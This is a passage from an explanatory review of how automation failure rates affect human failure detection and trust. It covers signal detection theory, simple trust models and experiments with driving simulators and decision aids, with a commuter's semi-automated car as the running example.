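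The gap closed mostly because the students without the aid became almost ten seconds slower, as people usually do in long sessions of this task. The aided students became only about two seconds faster, so the smaller gap is not strong evidence that the first failure taught them to be more careful. The failure may have protected them from a similar decline, or they may have had less room to slow down because they were slow from the start.

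The aid made no real difference to whether students detected the conflicts at all. All 40 students noticed the early conflict, while 15 of the 20 with the aid and 16 of the 20 without it noticed the one in the last half-hour. If Thackray and Touchstone had tested only the students with the aid, they would have seen detection fall from 100% to 75% and might have blamed complacency. But detection also fell to 80% among the students without the aid, so most of this fall had another cause. Molloy and Parasuraman had no such comparison group, so the same could be true of some of the decline they found.

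People also varied widely around the average for the first failure. Detection times for students with the aid were strongly skewed towards long delays, with a standard deviation of 19 seconds, compared with about 7 seconds for the others. Some students apparently relied heavily on the aid, while others kept checking for themselves.

These students may have detected more failures than those with three tasks in the 1996 experiment for at least two reasons. First, the researchers had told them that the aid would miss a few conflicts and that catching these was an important part of their job. Thackray and Touchstone thought this role might have kept the students motivated, and both groups reported similar effort and attentiveness afterwards. Second, the students still had to scan every label for the three Xs, because the aid did not help with those, so they were already looking at the right part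 of the screen when it missed a conflict. The students with three tasks had to look away from steering a target and managing fuel to see the engine gauges.

Thackray and Touchstone warned against applying their results to real systems with extremely low failure rates. They thought a definite answer might need long field studies in which researchers introduced occasional failures under real or highly realistic conditions. Such studies remain difficult, and researchers are still publishing advice on how to run them, most recently in *Vigilance Research Beyond the Laboratory* (2026).

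### Expecting a failure without having seen one

People form expectations about automation from experience and from what others tell them. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) separated these two influences in a simulated air traffic control task. Participants worked either by hand or with automation that detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft. The automation failed only once, when it missed a conflict.

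The researchers used instructions to lead some participants to expect the automation to be equally reliable throughout and others to expect its reliability to change. The single failure came when participants expected reliability to be either high or low. Until then, everyone with automation had seen it work correctly every time, so any difference between them in detecting the failure would reflect the instructions.

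Participants detected the failure better when it came at a time of low expected reliability. This may help explain the 1993 result. People whose automation alternated between good and bad periods could learn that it sometimes became much worse, so they may have checked it more often. Bowden and colleagues showed that an instruction can have a similar effect even before the automation fails.

The commuter also has expectations of this kind. She knows that her car once wandered where the lane markings had worn away, so she may watch more carefully on that stretch. On the rest of her route, 125 hours without trouble have led her to expect the car to steer correctly. If the next failure happens there, her situation will resemble the less favourable condition of the experiment. However, her expectation comes from half a year of experience, while the participants' came from an instruction given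 a few minutes earlier, and the two may differ in strength.

The experiment by Bowden and colleagues also bears on the argument that it can be rational to give other tasks more attention when automation is reliable. Automation reduced the participants' workload, but they did not use the attention they saved to do better on the tasks they still had to do by hand. They also felt less engaged.

### The same single failure can be easy or hard to notice

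A larger experiment from the same research group, published in 2025, showed that detection of a single failure depends heavily on what the automation does. It had 192 participants, or 48 in each of the four conditions if they were divided equally. The task was again simulated air traffic control, with two kinds of automation. One highlighted aircraft that were in conflict or would come close to it, and left the participant to resolve the conflict. The other resolved conflicts by itself.

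The researchers used participants who had only the automatic resolver, which failed once, as the baseline, and compared the other three conditions with it:

- With both systems, when only the resolver failed and the highlighting still worked, participants noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner, and the share who missed it was 8 percentage points lower.
- With both systems, when both failed on the same conflict, the share who missed it was 15 points higher.
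- With highlighting alone, when the highlighting failed, the share who missed it was 42 points higher.

A much larger share of people missed the failure with highlighting alone than with a system that did the whole job, even though the full system did more for them. The researchers attribute this to people relying too much on the highlighting to tell them where to look. When nothing was highlighted, people apparently assumed there was no conflict.

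All four conditions had a single failure, yet the share of people who missed it differed by as much as 50 percentage points. So an experimenter could match a real system's failure rate and still get a misleading result by giving people the wrong kind of display. Suppose the commuter's dashboard screen outlines every vehicle the car has detected. If she gets used to checking the screen instead of the road, she may overlook a stopped lorry that has no outline. A simulator study without such a screen would not reveal this problem, however rarely its automation failed.

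## Why are rarer failures missed more often?

People miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, partly because they want stronger evidence before they respond to something they rarely see. Even an ideal observer would need stronger evidence. But in an experiment with a very reliable system, people may also miss failures because they tire during a long session or look at the system less often. Researchers who record only whether someone caught the failure can't tell these causes apart.

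### Signal detection theory

Suppose the commuter's car moves slightly to the left in its lane. A gust of wind could have pushed it, or the steering could be failing. Signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out in a 1966 book, describes decisions of this kind, in which a signal (here, a failure) can look much like noise (ordinary driving). Four outcomes are possible:

- **Hit:** the steering is failing and she takes the wheel.
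- **Miss:** the steering is failing and she does nothing.
- **False alarm:** the steering is working and she takes the wheel.
- **Correct rejection:** the steering is working and she does nothing.

The hit rate is the share of failures an operator responds to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal events she responds to. Both depend on her sensitivity and criterion.

Sensitivity is how well she can tell a failure from a normal event. Researchers write it as d' ("d-prime") and calculate it from the two rates:

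d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The criterion is the amount of evidence she needs before she acts.

With a d' of 2, she might catch 84% of failures and take the wheel needlessly in 16% of normal events. If she acted on weaker evidence, she could catch 98% of failures but would also take the wheel in half of all normal events. If she waited for stronger evidence, her false-alarm rate could fall to 2%, but she would catch only half of the failures. Her ability to recognise a failure is the same in all three cases. Researchers therefore need the false-alarm rate as well as the miss rate to tell whether someone has become worse at recognising failures.

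### How many failures would an ideal observer miss?

The best criterion depends on how common failures are and how much each kind of mistake costs. To keep the total cost as low as possible, an observer should respond when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a failure as from a normal event:

β = (normal events / failures) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

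If failures become ten times rarer and the payoffs stay the same, β becomes roughly ten times larger.

Suppose that d' is 2, that correct decisions bring no reward or penalty, and that the penalty for a miss is 100 times that for a false alarm. At a failure rate of 12% per event, about the rate of the more reliable automation in the 1993 experiment, there are 7.3 normal events for every failure. β is then 0.073, so the observer should respond even if the evidence is 13 times as likely in a normal event as in a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, there are 999 normal events for every failure and β is about 10, so the observer should respond only if the evidence is at least about 10 times as likely in a failure as in a normal event.

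If the evidence from failures and from normal events follows normal distributions with the same spread, the ideal hit rate is

hit rate = Φ(d'/2 − ln β / d')

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. This produces the following results.

| Failures per event | β | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Failures missed in 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.073 | 99% | 62% | about 130 |
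| 1% | 0.99 | 84% | 16% | about 160 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 44% | 1.6% | 56 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10% | 0.05% | 9 |

These numbers are illustrative, not measured. In theory, an observer who catches 99% of failures in an experiment could catch only 44% in a more reliable system without becoming less attentive or less able. The total number of missed failures still falls, from about 130 to 56, because far fewer failures occur.

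The share of failures an ideal observer catches depends heavily on how much worse a miss is assumed to be than a false alarm. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the ideal observer catches 98% of failures even when only 0.1% of events are failures. A crash could easily be 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary touch of the wheel, so an ideal driver might have to act on very weak evidence. But she would then take over in 56% of normal events, and the automation would be of little use to her.

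The calculation also treats each event as a single decision, but evidence in a car usually builds up. A drift that could be wind at first may be an obvious fault two seconds later. A driver with a strict criterion may therefore respond late instead of missing the failure.

### Rare hazards in road videos

People become less willing to report road hazards when hazards are rare. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) recruited licensed drivers aged 20 to 35 online and showed them dashboard-camera clips, each a third of a second long. Some clips contained a hazard that called for an immediate response, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. Participants pressed one key if they had seen a hazard and another if they hadn't, and then learned whether they were right.

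In one session, 220 of 440 clips (50%) contained a hazard. In the other, on a different day, 20 of 500 (4%) did, which is within the range Grier gave as typical of vigilance experiments. The 16 participants missed 18.2% of hazards when hazards were common and 39.7% when they were rare. Their false-alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Sensitivity did not change significantly (d' was 2.31 with common hazards and 2.53 with rare ones), so the extra misses came from a stricter criterion for reporting a hazard.

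The participants moved their criterion less than an ideal observer maximizing correct answers would have. With a d' of 2.4, that observer would miss about 12% of hazards at a prevalence of 50% and about 55% at 4%. So the participants' higher miss rate for rare hazards isn't evidence that they were careless.

Kosovicheva and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants and several changes.

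| Procedure | Hazard rates | Missed at the higher rate | Missed at the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every clip | 50% and 4% | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| No feedback after clips | 50% and 4% | 23.6% | 26.6% |
| Feedback only after a missed hazard | 50% and 4% | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| Feedback, with a chance to correct each answer | 50% and 4% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Feedback, with rarer hazards | 10% and 1% | 36.6% | 56.9% |

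The prevalence effect persisted when people could correct their answers, so they weren't just pressing the usual key out of habit. In the last experiment, the researchers told half of the 32 participants about the effect and asked them to look out for rare hazards. This made no significant difference, so telling drivers that failures are rare and easy to miss may not help much. The 56.9% miss rate at 1% prevalence is less certain than the others because each participant saw only five hazards at that prevalence.

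The prevalence effect was not significant when participants got no feedback after each clip. This complicates the comparison with driving, where nobody tells drivers whether their decisions were correct. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers give themselves feedback, for instance when they realise they braked unnecessarily, and that many such false alarms could make them slower to respond to real hazards. The commuter would often notice a needless takeover, but she might never learn of a missed failure that did no harm. If the suggestion is right, her experience would push her towards a stricter criterion, but the experiment did not test this.

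The participants also had no car to control and nothing to lose. Higher stakes should in theory make people respond to weaker evidence, but according to Kosovicheva and colleagues, earlier research found that payoffs may change the criterion less than prevalence does. Experts who read medical images also miss rare abnormalities, even though those misses can be fatal. The effect may therefore persist on the road despite the danger of a crash.

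### Pilots and failures in a lunar lander

Marquez and Ramirez, in *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, found a difference in sensitivity instead. They tested ten pilots in a motion simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Each trial simulated the last part of a descent to the Moon and lasted 80 seconds if the autopilot flew or 95 seconds if the pilot did. In some trials a thruster got stuck on or the radar produced noisy readings, and the pilot had to notice and identify the problem.

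Five pilots encountered a failure in 8 of 32 test trials (25%), or about 10 failures per hour of simulated flight. The other five encountered one in 24 of 32 (75%), or about 31 per hour. All ten had trained with failures in half of the trials, so that training would not lead the two groups to expect different rates.

The pilots who encountered more failures had higher sensitivity (p = 0.048), but the groups did not differ significantly in criterion (p = 0.84). The group with more failures had a mean hit rate of 92.5%. Marquez and Ramirez give 87.5% in their text for the group with fewer failures, but the figures in their table, 83% with the autopilot and 78% in manual flight, average about 80%. False alarms occurred in 14% of failure-free trials in the group with more failures and 19% in the group with fewer.

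This is weak evidence that rarity lowers sensitivity. With five pilots in each group, one group may have been better at the task, and the p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The pilots with 24 failures also had three times as much practice at recognising failures during the test. The criterion may have stayed the same because a rate of 25% is not rare, or because the pilots had too little feedback to learn the rate, since the paper mentions feedback only during training.

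The study also can't measure complacency about automation, because the failures were in the spacecraft and the automation never failed. Whether the pilot or the autopilot was flying made no significant difference.

Marquez and Ramirez recommend assessing pilots at both high and low failure rates. For studying other influences on failure detection, they prefer one consistent rate, ideally a high one. A high rate makes experiments more efficient, as the earlier sample-size calculations showed, but this approach works only if those influences have the same effect when failures are rare. A display that helps people who expect a failure every few minutes might do little for someone who has stopped looking at the display.

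### Three causes that experiments mix

A person with a shifted criterion looks at the evidence but decides it is too weak. Hits and false alarms both fall, while sensitivity stays about the same, as in the video experiment. With a vigilance decrement, detection gets worse during the session, so researchers need to compare early and late failures at the same failure rate. A person who looks at the instruments less often may never see the evidence, and only eye tracking or a similar record can show this directly.

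Looking less often can also appear as a loss of sensitivity. Someone who is reading a message when the steering fails can't respond to the failure, however good she is at recognising one. If people don't respond to failures they haven't seen,

share of failures detected = share looked at in time × share recognised when looked at

In the 1996 single-failure experiment, students with three tasks detected 58% of failures. They may have missed the other 42% because they didn't look in time, or because they looked but didn't recognise the failure. The right remedy depends on the reason, since a clearer engine gauge would help students who looked but were unsure, but not those who were busy with the fuel task.

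The video experiment isolates the criterion unusually well. Its clips lasted a third of a second, which left no time to look elsewhere. The sessions with common and rare hazards both lasted about half an hour and offered breaks, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

Experiments on complacency rarely separate the causes so well. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) found that monitoring got worse as the system became more reliable and as people gained experience with it. More reliable automation makes failures rarer, which can shift the criterion, and gives people a reason to look elsewhere. More experience means more time on the task as well as more knowledge of the system. The finding could therefore come from any or all of the three causes, though it matters for safety whatever the cause.

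The causes also overlap. Kosovicheva and colleagues cite research that attributes the vigilance decrement to a shift in criterion rather than a loss of sensitivity. If so, people who watch a reliable system for half an hour may get worse at noticing failures partly because they have learned that it rarely fails.

### When is looking less often a mistake?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to treating missed failures as proof of complacency. An operator with several instruments can look at only one at a time and should look less often at those that seldom need attention. Even if the operator divides attention as well as possible, some failures will occur while the operator is looking elsewhere, so a missed failure alone doesn't show that the operator monitored too little. In a passage reproduced in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they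 also wrote that calling an operator "complacent" blames the operator for what may be poor system design.

A simple example shows when the objection holds. Suppose an engine fault is visible for ten seconds, after which it is too late to act. One look finds any fault that began in the past ten seconds. If looks are at least ten seconds apart, each is worthwhile when

failures per hour × (10 / 3,600) × cost of a miss > cost of a look

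The lower failure rate in the 1993 experiment was 12 an hour. At that rate, one look in 30 finds a fault, so looking is worthwhile if missing a fault is worse than making 30 looks. Craig estimated one critical event in 80 hours, and at that rate one look in 28,800 finds a fault. If each look takes one second away from other work, looking is then worthwhile only if missing a fault is worse than losing eight hours of work.

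An office worker who supervises invoice-sorting software could reasonably stop checking at that rate, because one misplaced invoice rarely wastes a day's work. But a missed steering failure might kill someone, so the objection, though sound in general, gives the commuter little excuse to stop checking, especially when her other task is reading a message.

To answer the objection, researchers need the optimal rate of checking. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to calculate it in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks. They then applied the model to data from earlier research.

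In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which seems to conflict with the idea that people should look less often at more reliable systems. The engine example has a similar property. If a miss is serious enough to make looking worthwhile, the operator should look every ten seconds whether the engine fails 12 times an hour or once, because looking less often would miss some faults and looking more often would catch no more. A lower failure rate changes the best strategy only if failures become so rare that looking is no longer worthwhile.

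By this standard, people who used automation whose reliability was constant and high monitored it inefficiently. This supports the view that they were not simply making the best use of their attention. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson argued was inconsistent with complacency as the explanation for their poor performance. People who were becoming complacent should have moved away from the best strategy as they got used to the automation. Perhaps the participants were still learning how to divide their attention between the tasks.

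This judgment depends on the costs the researchers chose. To judge the commuter the same way, they would also need to know how long she has to respond to a silent steering failure, because that time determines how often she has to look, as the ten seconds did for the engine.

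## How does the failure rate shape trust within a session?

Trust drops when automation fails and recovers over the successes that follow, so how high it can rise depends largely on the number of successes between failures. When failures come every few minutes, the next one often arrives before trust has recovered. When they come once in a thousand events, trust has time to recover fully, but a laboratory session usually ends too soon to observe this. Several experiments fit this account. The exceptions suggest that trust also depends on how the automation performed at the start and on whether people can tell that it has failed.

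### Gains and losses, one event at a time

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published an experiment in which volunteers ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could set each of two pumps and a heater to automatic or manual control. They completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten as training, and rated their trust after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trial 26 and again on trial 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

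Lee (1992) also found, in the dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, that the effects of a fault on trust were spread over several trials. Lee and Moray therefore predicted trust on each trial from trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. In one of Lee's later experiments, operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it, so this lag may also matter for complacency. If frequent failures keep trust low, they may also keep people checking.

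Lee and Moray's volunteers met few faults, but the participants in Yang, Schemanske and Searle's *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) met many more. The 75 participants studied 150 pictures and then did 40 trials, each time picking which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial they made a first choice, received a recommendation from a decision aid and made a final choice. They then learned whether the final choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The 60 people who took part in person needed about nine minutes for the 40 trials. At that pace, the most reliable aid failed about 27 times an hour and the least reliable about 80 times.

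| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it. Trust fell less when participants ignored the bad advice and got the right answer than when they followed it and got the wrong one, although the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this an outcome bias. If it also applies to driving, the commuter will lose less trust after a lapse in lane centring that she corrects at once than after the same lapse ending against a kerb. Her trust could then stay high through several lapses, as long as they all end harmlessly.

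Participants gained more trust from good advice when their own first choice had been wrong. So someone who steers well without help may gain little trust from each curve the car handles correctly.

After the last trial, trust averaged 57 with the 70% aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid. The size of individual gains and losses in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The least reliable aid apparently ended up with the lowest trust because it failed more often, not because each failure lowered trust more.

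### A simple model of the plateau

If every success added 1.5 points and every failure removed 4.3, trust would rise without limit at any failure rate below about 26%. Since the scale ends at 100, gains have to shrink as trust gets close to the top. A simple way to allow for this is to put trust, T, on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that

- a success raises trust by a(1 − T), a fixed fraction of the distance to full trust
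- a failure lowers trust by bT, a fixed fraction of the trust that is there.

This is only an illustration. If p is the share of events that fail, average trust stops changing when expected gains and losses are equal:

(1 − p) × a × (1 − T) = p × b × T

Solving for T gives the long-run mean:

long-run mean = (1 − p)a / [(1 − p)a + pb]

If a and b were equal, this would be the automation's reliability, 1 − p. If failures weigh more than successes, trust settles lower.

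Suppose that a is 0.02 and b is 0.2, and that trust starts at 0.5. Average trust after n events is then

long-run mean + (0.5 − long-run mean) × [1 − (1 − p)a − pb]ⁿ

| Failures per event | Mean trust after 40 events | Long-run mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 0.99 |

After 40 events, trust is almost the same at failure rates of 1% and 0.1%, because most people have not seen a failure at either rate. An experimenter could therefore use a realistic failure rate and still underestimate trust by stopping too early. At 0.1%, average trust reaches 0.95 after about 123 events.

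At a failure rate of 10%, by contrast, trust has already reached its long-run level after 40 events. An experimenter who checks will find that the ratings have levelled off, but at the value for a system that fails in one event out of ten. A longer session with the same system would not bring them any closer to the value for a reliable car.

The failure rate affects trust by determining how much it recovers between failures. At a 0.1% failure rate, trust is typically near 0.99 before a failure and drops to about 0.79 after it. The next 35 successes restore half of the loss, and hundreds more usually follow before the next failure. At 10%, only about nine successes separate one failure from the next, which is enough to close just 17% of the gap to full trust.

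These results depend on how much a failure lowers trust relative to how much a success raises it, and a ratio of ten to one is steeper than Yang and colleagues found. When trust was around 70, their participants gained about 1.5 points per success and lost about 4.3 per failure, which corresponds to a = 0.05 and b = 0.06. With these values and a starting trust of 0.7, the model gives 0.67, 0.76 and 0.86 after 40 trials with the three aids, compared with observed averages of 0.57, 0.74 and 0.82. The match is reasonably close, but this is a weak test because a and b come from the same ratings.

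With the gentler values, lowering the failure rate from 10% to 1% raises long-run trust from 0.88 to 0.99, a much smaller change than the rise from 0.47 to 0.91 with the harsher values. So we can't use the model to estimate how far an inflated failure rate depresses trust until someone measures a and b for the task in question. A steering failure at motorway speed could reduce trust far more than a wrong answer about a picture, which cost participants at most part of a bonus of up to five dollars.

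### Trust can recover faster than it grew

Researchers at Ulm University measured trust before and after a malfunction in two driving-simulator experiments. In the first, 31 people travelled 23 miles (37 km) along a motorway in a Level 3 car while playing Tetris on a tablet. The researchers paused the simulation after each of seven automated overtaking manoeuvres and asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 7. For 16 of them, the car malfunctioned about halfway through. It alerted them with a sound and a symbol, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

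Among those 16, average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then rose to 5.74 after the next manoeuvre. By the last manoeuvre it was 5.99, which was not statistically significantly different from the 5.72 among people who had seen no malfunction.

The drop and the recovery fit the model, except that in the model every success closes the same fraction of the distance to full trust. The first manoeuvre after the malfunction closed about 35% of that distance, while the next two closed only 8% and 13%. Part of the rebound may come from the questionnaire, because the researchers used a longer version right after the malfunction than before it or later. Ratings in the other group also dipped slightly at that point and then rose by 0.27, but that is less than half the 0.68 rise among people who had seen the malfunction. Perhaps participants saw the malfunction as an isolated incident because it ended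 in a safe stop, and quickly went back to their earlier opinion of the car.

The second experiment, with 47 people, showed that expectations also affect trust. Before the drive, the researchers told some participants that glare from large white surfaces could confuse the sensors, and let them experience a malfunction and the safe stop in a practice run. When the car later malfunctioned, this group's trust barely changed, from 5.75 to 5.67. Among people given neither the explanation nor the practice, it fell from 5.60 to 5.13 and then recovered to 5.55.

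In the model, a failure always removes the same fraction of trust, whether or not the person expected it. The Ulm results suggest that b should be smaller for people who know what a failure looks like and why it happens. Participants in most experiments get an introduction and a practice drive, which may reduce the effect of later failures. The commuter learned about her car's limits only from what she happened to read or notice, so a comparable failure could reduce her trust more.

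### When the automation improves and trust still falls

The model can't explain one result from an online experiment at Dalhousie University. Ninety-eight people judged whether a pattern of small squares was mostly blue or orange, with the colours in a ratio of 51 to 49. An automated aid gave a recommendation each time. For 53 people, the aid was right in 50% of the first 50 trials and improved by ten percentage points in each block of 50, until it was perfect in the sixth. For the other 45, it started out perfect and got worse in the same steps. Both groups therefore saw 75 failures in 300 trials, but in opposite order. They rated their trust every ten trials.

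When the aid got worse, trust declined after a delay, similar to the lag in the pasteurisation plant. When the aid got better, trust fell steadily over the experiment, though it should have risen. It did not rise even during the last block, when the aid was right 50 times in a row. In the model, 50 successes would close 64% of the distance to full trust if a were 0.02, and trust can't fall without a failure, whatever the value of a.

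The poor start is one possible explanation. When the choice is between two colours, an aid that is right half the time is no better than guessing, and participants may have dismissed it. The researchers repeated the experiment with 49 new participants and an aid that started at 70% accuracy and was perfect from the fourth block onwards. This time, trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off.

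However, participants never learned whether they or the aid had been right, and with a ratio of 51 to 49 they could rarely have seen it themselves, so successes they didn't notice couldn't have raised their trust. There is a hint of this in the first block, where people with the 70% aid reported lower trust than people with the 50% aid had. If participants could have judged the two aids accurately, trust should have been higher with the 70% aid.

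The people whose trust fell also became more accurate as the aid improved, which suggests that they followed its advice at least some of the time despite their low trust ratings.

Drivers get more feedback than this, because they can see whether the car has stayed in its lane, but less than the participants who learned the correct answer after every trial. The order of events also matters for researchers. An experimenter might begin with a block of frequent failures, to teach participants what failures look like, and then switch to a realistic rate. If the first block can keep trust low for another 250 trials, the ratings at the end may still reflect it.

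### A takeover request can cost as much trust as a failure

A single announced handover can lower trust for the rest of a session. In *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, Mishler (2019) had 122 students supervise a simulated Level 2 car on seven drives. Six lasted five to six minutes each, but the fourth ended after three, when roadworks blocked the lane. In one group the car steered round the roadworks, in another it sounded a takeover request about six seconds before reaching them, and in the third it drove on without warning. The second and third groups each had one such event in about 36 minutes of driving, or fewer than two an hour, which is a low rate for a laboratory study.

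The warning greatly improved safety but made little difference to trust. Of the students who received it, 98% avoided a crash, compared with 38% of those who had to notice the danger themselves. Trust had risen over the first three drives, but after the fourth it fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. It stayed level among students whose car had avoided the roadworks by itself.

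After the fourth drive, trust was somewhat lower in the group that met the silent failure, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. An outcome bias should have made the silent failure more damaging to trust, because 26 of the 42 students who met it crashed. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment can't show that a request and a failure reduce trust by exactly the same amount, but it suggests that people may count a takeover request as a failure even when the system is working as designed. Nobody had told these students why the car was handing over control, and an explanation might have helped, as it did at Ulm.

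Over the last three drives, trust rose again in both groups but did not return to its earlier level. The Ulm participants recovered much faster from a malfunction. The crashes can't fully explain the slower recovery, because trust also stayed low among the students who had received a warning, nearly all of whom were unharmed. The effect of takeover requests varied at Ulm too. Trust recovered after the first request, but after a second near the end, it was still falling at the final rating.

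Mishler notes that some earlier researchers found no loss of trust after takeover requests. They compared trust ratings from before and after a drive, and their participants kept driving after the request, so trust may have recovered before the second rating. Measuring trust immediately after a failure can therefore lead to a different conclusion from measuring it at the end of the drive.

Takeover requests also make laboratory sessions harder to compare with ordinary driving. A student in a study who gets four or five requests in an hour may lose trust in the car each time. A commuter takes over just as often, but mostly by choice, so she has little reason to blame the car.

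### More failures or stranger ones?

Researchers often change the kind of failure together with its frequency, which makes it hard to tell what lowered trust. Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality*, studied 16 people who were new to adaptive cruise control. Each person made four simulator drives about a week apart, with five scripted situations per drive.

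For eight people, three of the five situations in each drive were ones that adaptive cruise control could not handle and that drivers meet fairly often, such as a group of cyclists in the lane or heavy traffic near an exit. The other two were harmless, such as a row of billboards. For the other eight people, the researchers replaced the harmless situations with unusual ones that the system also could not handle, such as a vehicle ahead straddling two lanes. Over the four drives, the first group met 12 situations beyond the system's limits and the second met 20.

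Trust averaged 4.7 in the group with 12 and 3.6 in the group with 20, and did not change significantly from one visit to the next. Pradhan and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the difference between the groups, but each group had only eight people, so a few sceptical individuals could have produced much of it.

The second group met situations that the researchers called "rare" because they thought them uncommon on real roads, but these made up two of every five scripted situations in the simulator. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens to trust when failures are rare. The lower trust could be due to the unusual situations, the larger number of failures or both. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for drivers' understanding of the system, which was better in the second group. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving a third group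 five common failures per drive.

If only the scripted situations are counted, the system failed every time for the second group, and the model predicts that their trust would fall towards zero. Their trust stayed well above the bottom of the scale, presumably because participants also credited the system for the uneventful stretches in between. To fit the model to driving, a researcher would have to decide how many successes those stretches contain, and the estimate of *a* would depend on that number.

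The group with more failures trusted the system less, but disengaged it in 15.6% of the common situations, compared with 25.8% in the other group. The numbers are small, and the researchers could not tell why this happened. Perhaps people who have just seen a car swerve in and out of the lane no longer think a few cyclists are worth reacting to.

### How far must reliability fall before people notice?

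A system can also become less reliable without any warning to its users, for instance after a software update or when a sensor gets dirty. People then have to infer the change from the errors they see. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to look for scratches on smartphone screens. Participants first got to know the aid over about 60 trials, with its reliability at either 75% or 90%. In the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower, and participants pressed a button if they thought it had declined.

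The table shows how many percentage points the aid had to lose for a typical participant to have a 50% chance of reporting a decline.

| Trials watched | Initial reliability 75% | Initial reliability 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 | 15.7 |
| 40 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| 60 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 80 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The values above 10 are extrapolations, because no aid in the experiment lost more than 10 points. Even so, 20 trials were clearly too few. Tan and colleagues estimate that only about 14% of typical participants would have reported a loss of 10 points by then.

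Participants probably could not have detected the drop in reliability much better than they did. An aid that is 90% reliable makes two errors in 20 trials on average, and one that has dropped to 80% makes four. But the 90% aid will make four or more errors by chance in about 13% of 20-trial runs, and anyone who concluded from four errors that reliability had dropped would be wrong in those runs.

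After more trials, smaller drops in the aid's reliability were enough for participants to report a decline. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the researchers counted whether a participant had pressed the button by a given trial. That count can only go up, and it includes false alarms. According to the fitted model, a typical participant would have reported a decline by trial 100 in 31% of cases when the aid had stayed at 75% reliability, and in 9% when it had stayed at 90%. The lower threshold for the 75% aid at the end therefore partly reflects a greater readiness to press the button rather than greater sensitivity.

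Reports increased more steeply with the size of the loss when the aid had started at 90%. This makes sense because a loss of 5 points raises the number of errors by half if the aid used to make 10 in 100 trials, but only by a fifth if it used to make 25. People who start with a very reliable system may be slow to suspect it but still distinguish well between a small decline and a large one.

All of these participants knew that the aid might get worse and had to watch for it as part of their task. They also saw at least ten errors in 100 trials. The commuter has much less evidence. Suppose an update doubles her car's rate of serious failures from one in 1,000 hours to one in 500. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance that she meets none in her next 125 hours of driving falls only from 88% to 78%. She will probably see no failure in that time, and her trust will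 keep rising despite the doubled failure rate.

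## Is the first failure different from later ones?

If the commuter's car ever steers towards a barrier, that will probably be its first serious failure with her in it. People seem to handle a first failure worse than a second one of the same kind, at least when the second follows within a couple of hours. It is less clear whether a first failure also reduces trust more, because the result depends on how much trust people had before the failure and when researchers ask them about it.

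### One name for several claims

"First-failure effect" can refer to two claims. The detection claim is that people notice or handle the first failure worse than later ones. The trust claim is that the first failure lowers trust more than later ones do. Either can be true without the other. If lane centring drops out for two seconds and the driver doesn't notice, she has missed the failure completely but has no reason to trust the car less. Another driver may correct the car at once but be so alarmed that she never switches the system on again.

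Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, traced the effect to Wickens and Xu (2002), who argued that a first failure can reduce trust and reliance more sharply than later failures do, and that this depends largely on the instructions people receive beforehand. Their argument extends the trust claim to what people do after the failure. Sanchez found only limited evidence for it, citing Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure experiment in favour and a 2002 study by Wickens, Xu and a colleague against.

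Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment only weakly supports either claim. They measured detection, not trust, and their students had already encountered eight failures in training. A study of single failures can show that people miss them, but not that the first failure is special, because it has no later failures for comparison. Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment allowed that comparison, but the aided students' disadvantage shrank after the first missed conflict mainly because the unaided students slowed down.

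*Learning From the Slips of Others* (2018) uses the term in yet another way, to mean that the first failure strongly anchors how a person deals with the system afterwards. Under this definition, the important question is how long that influence lasts.

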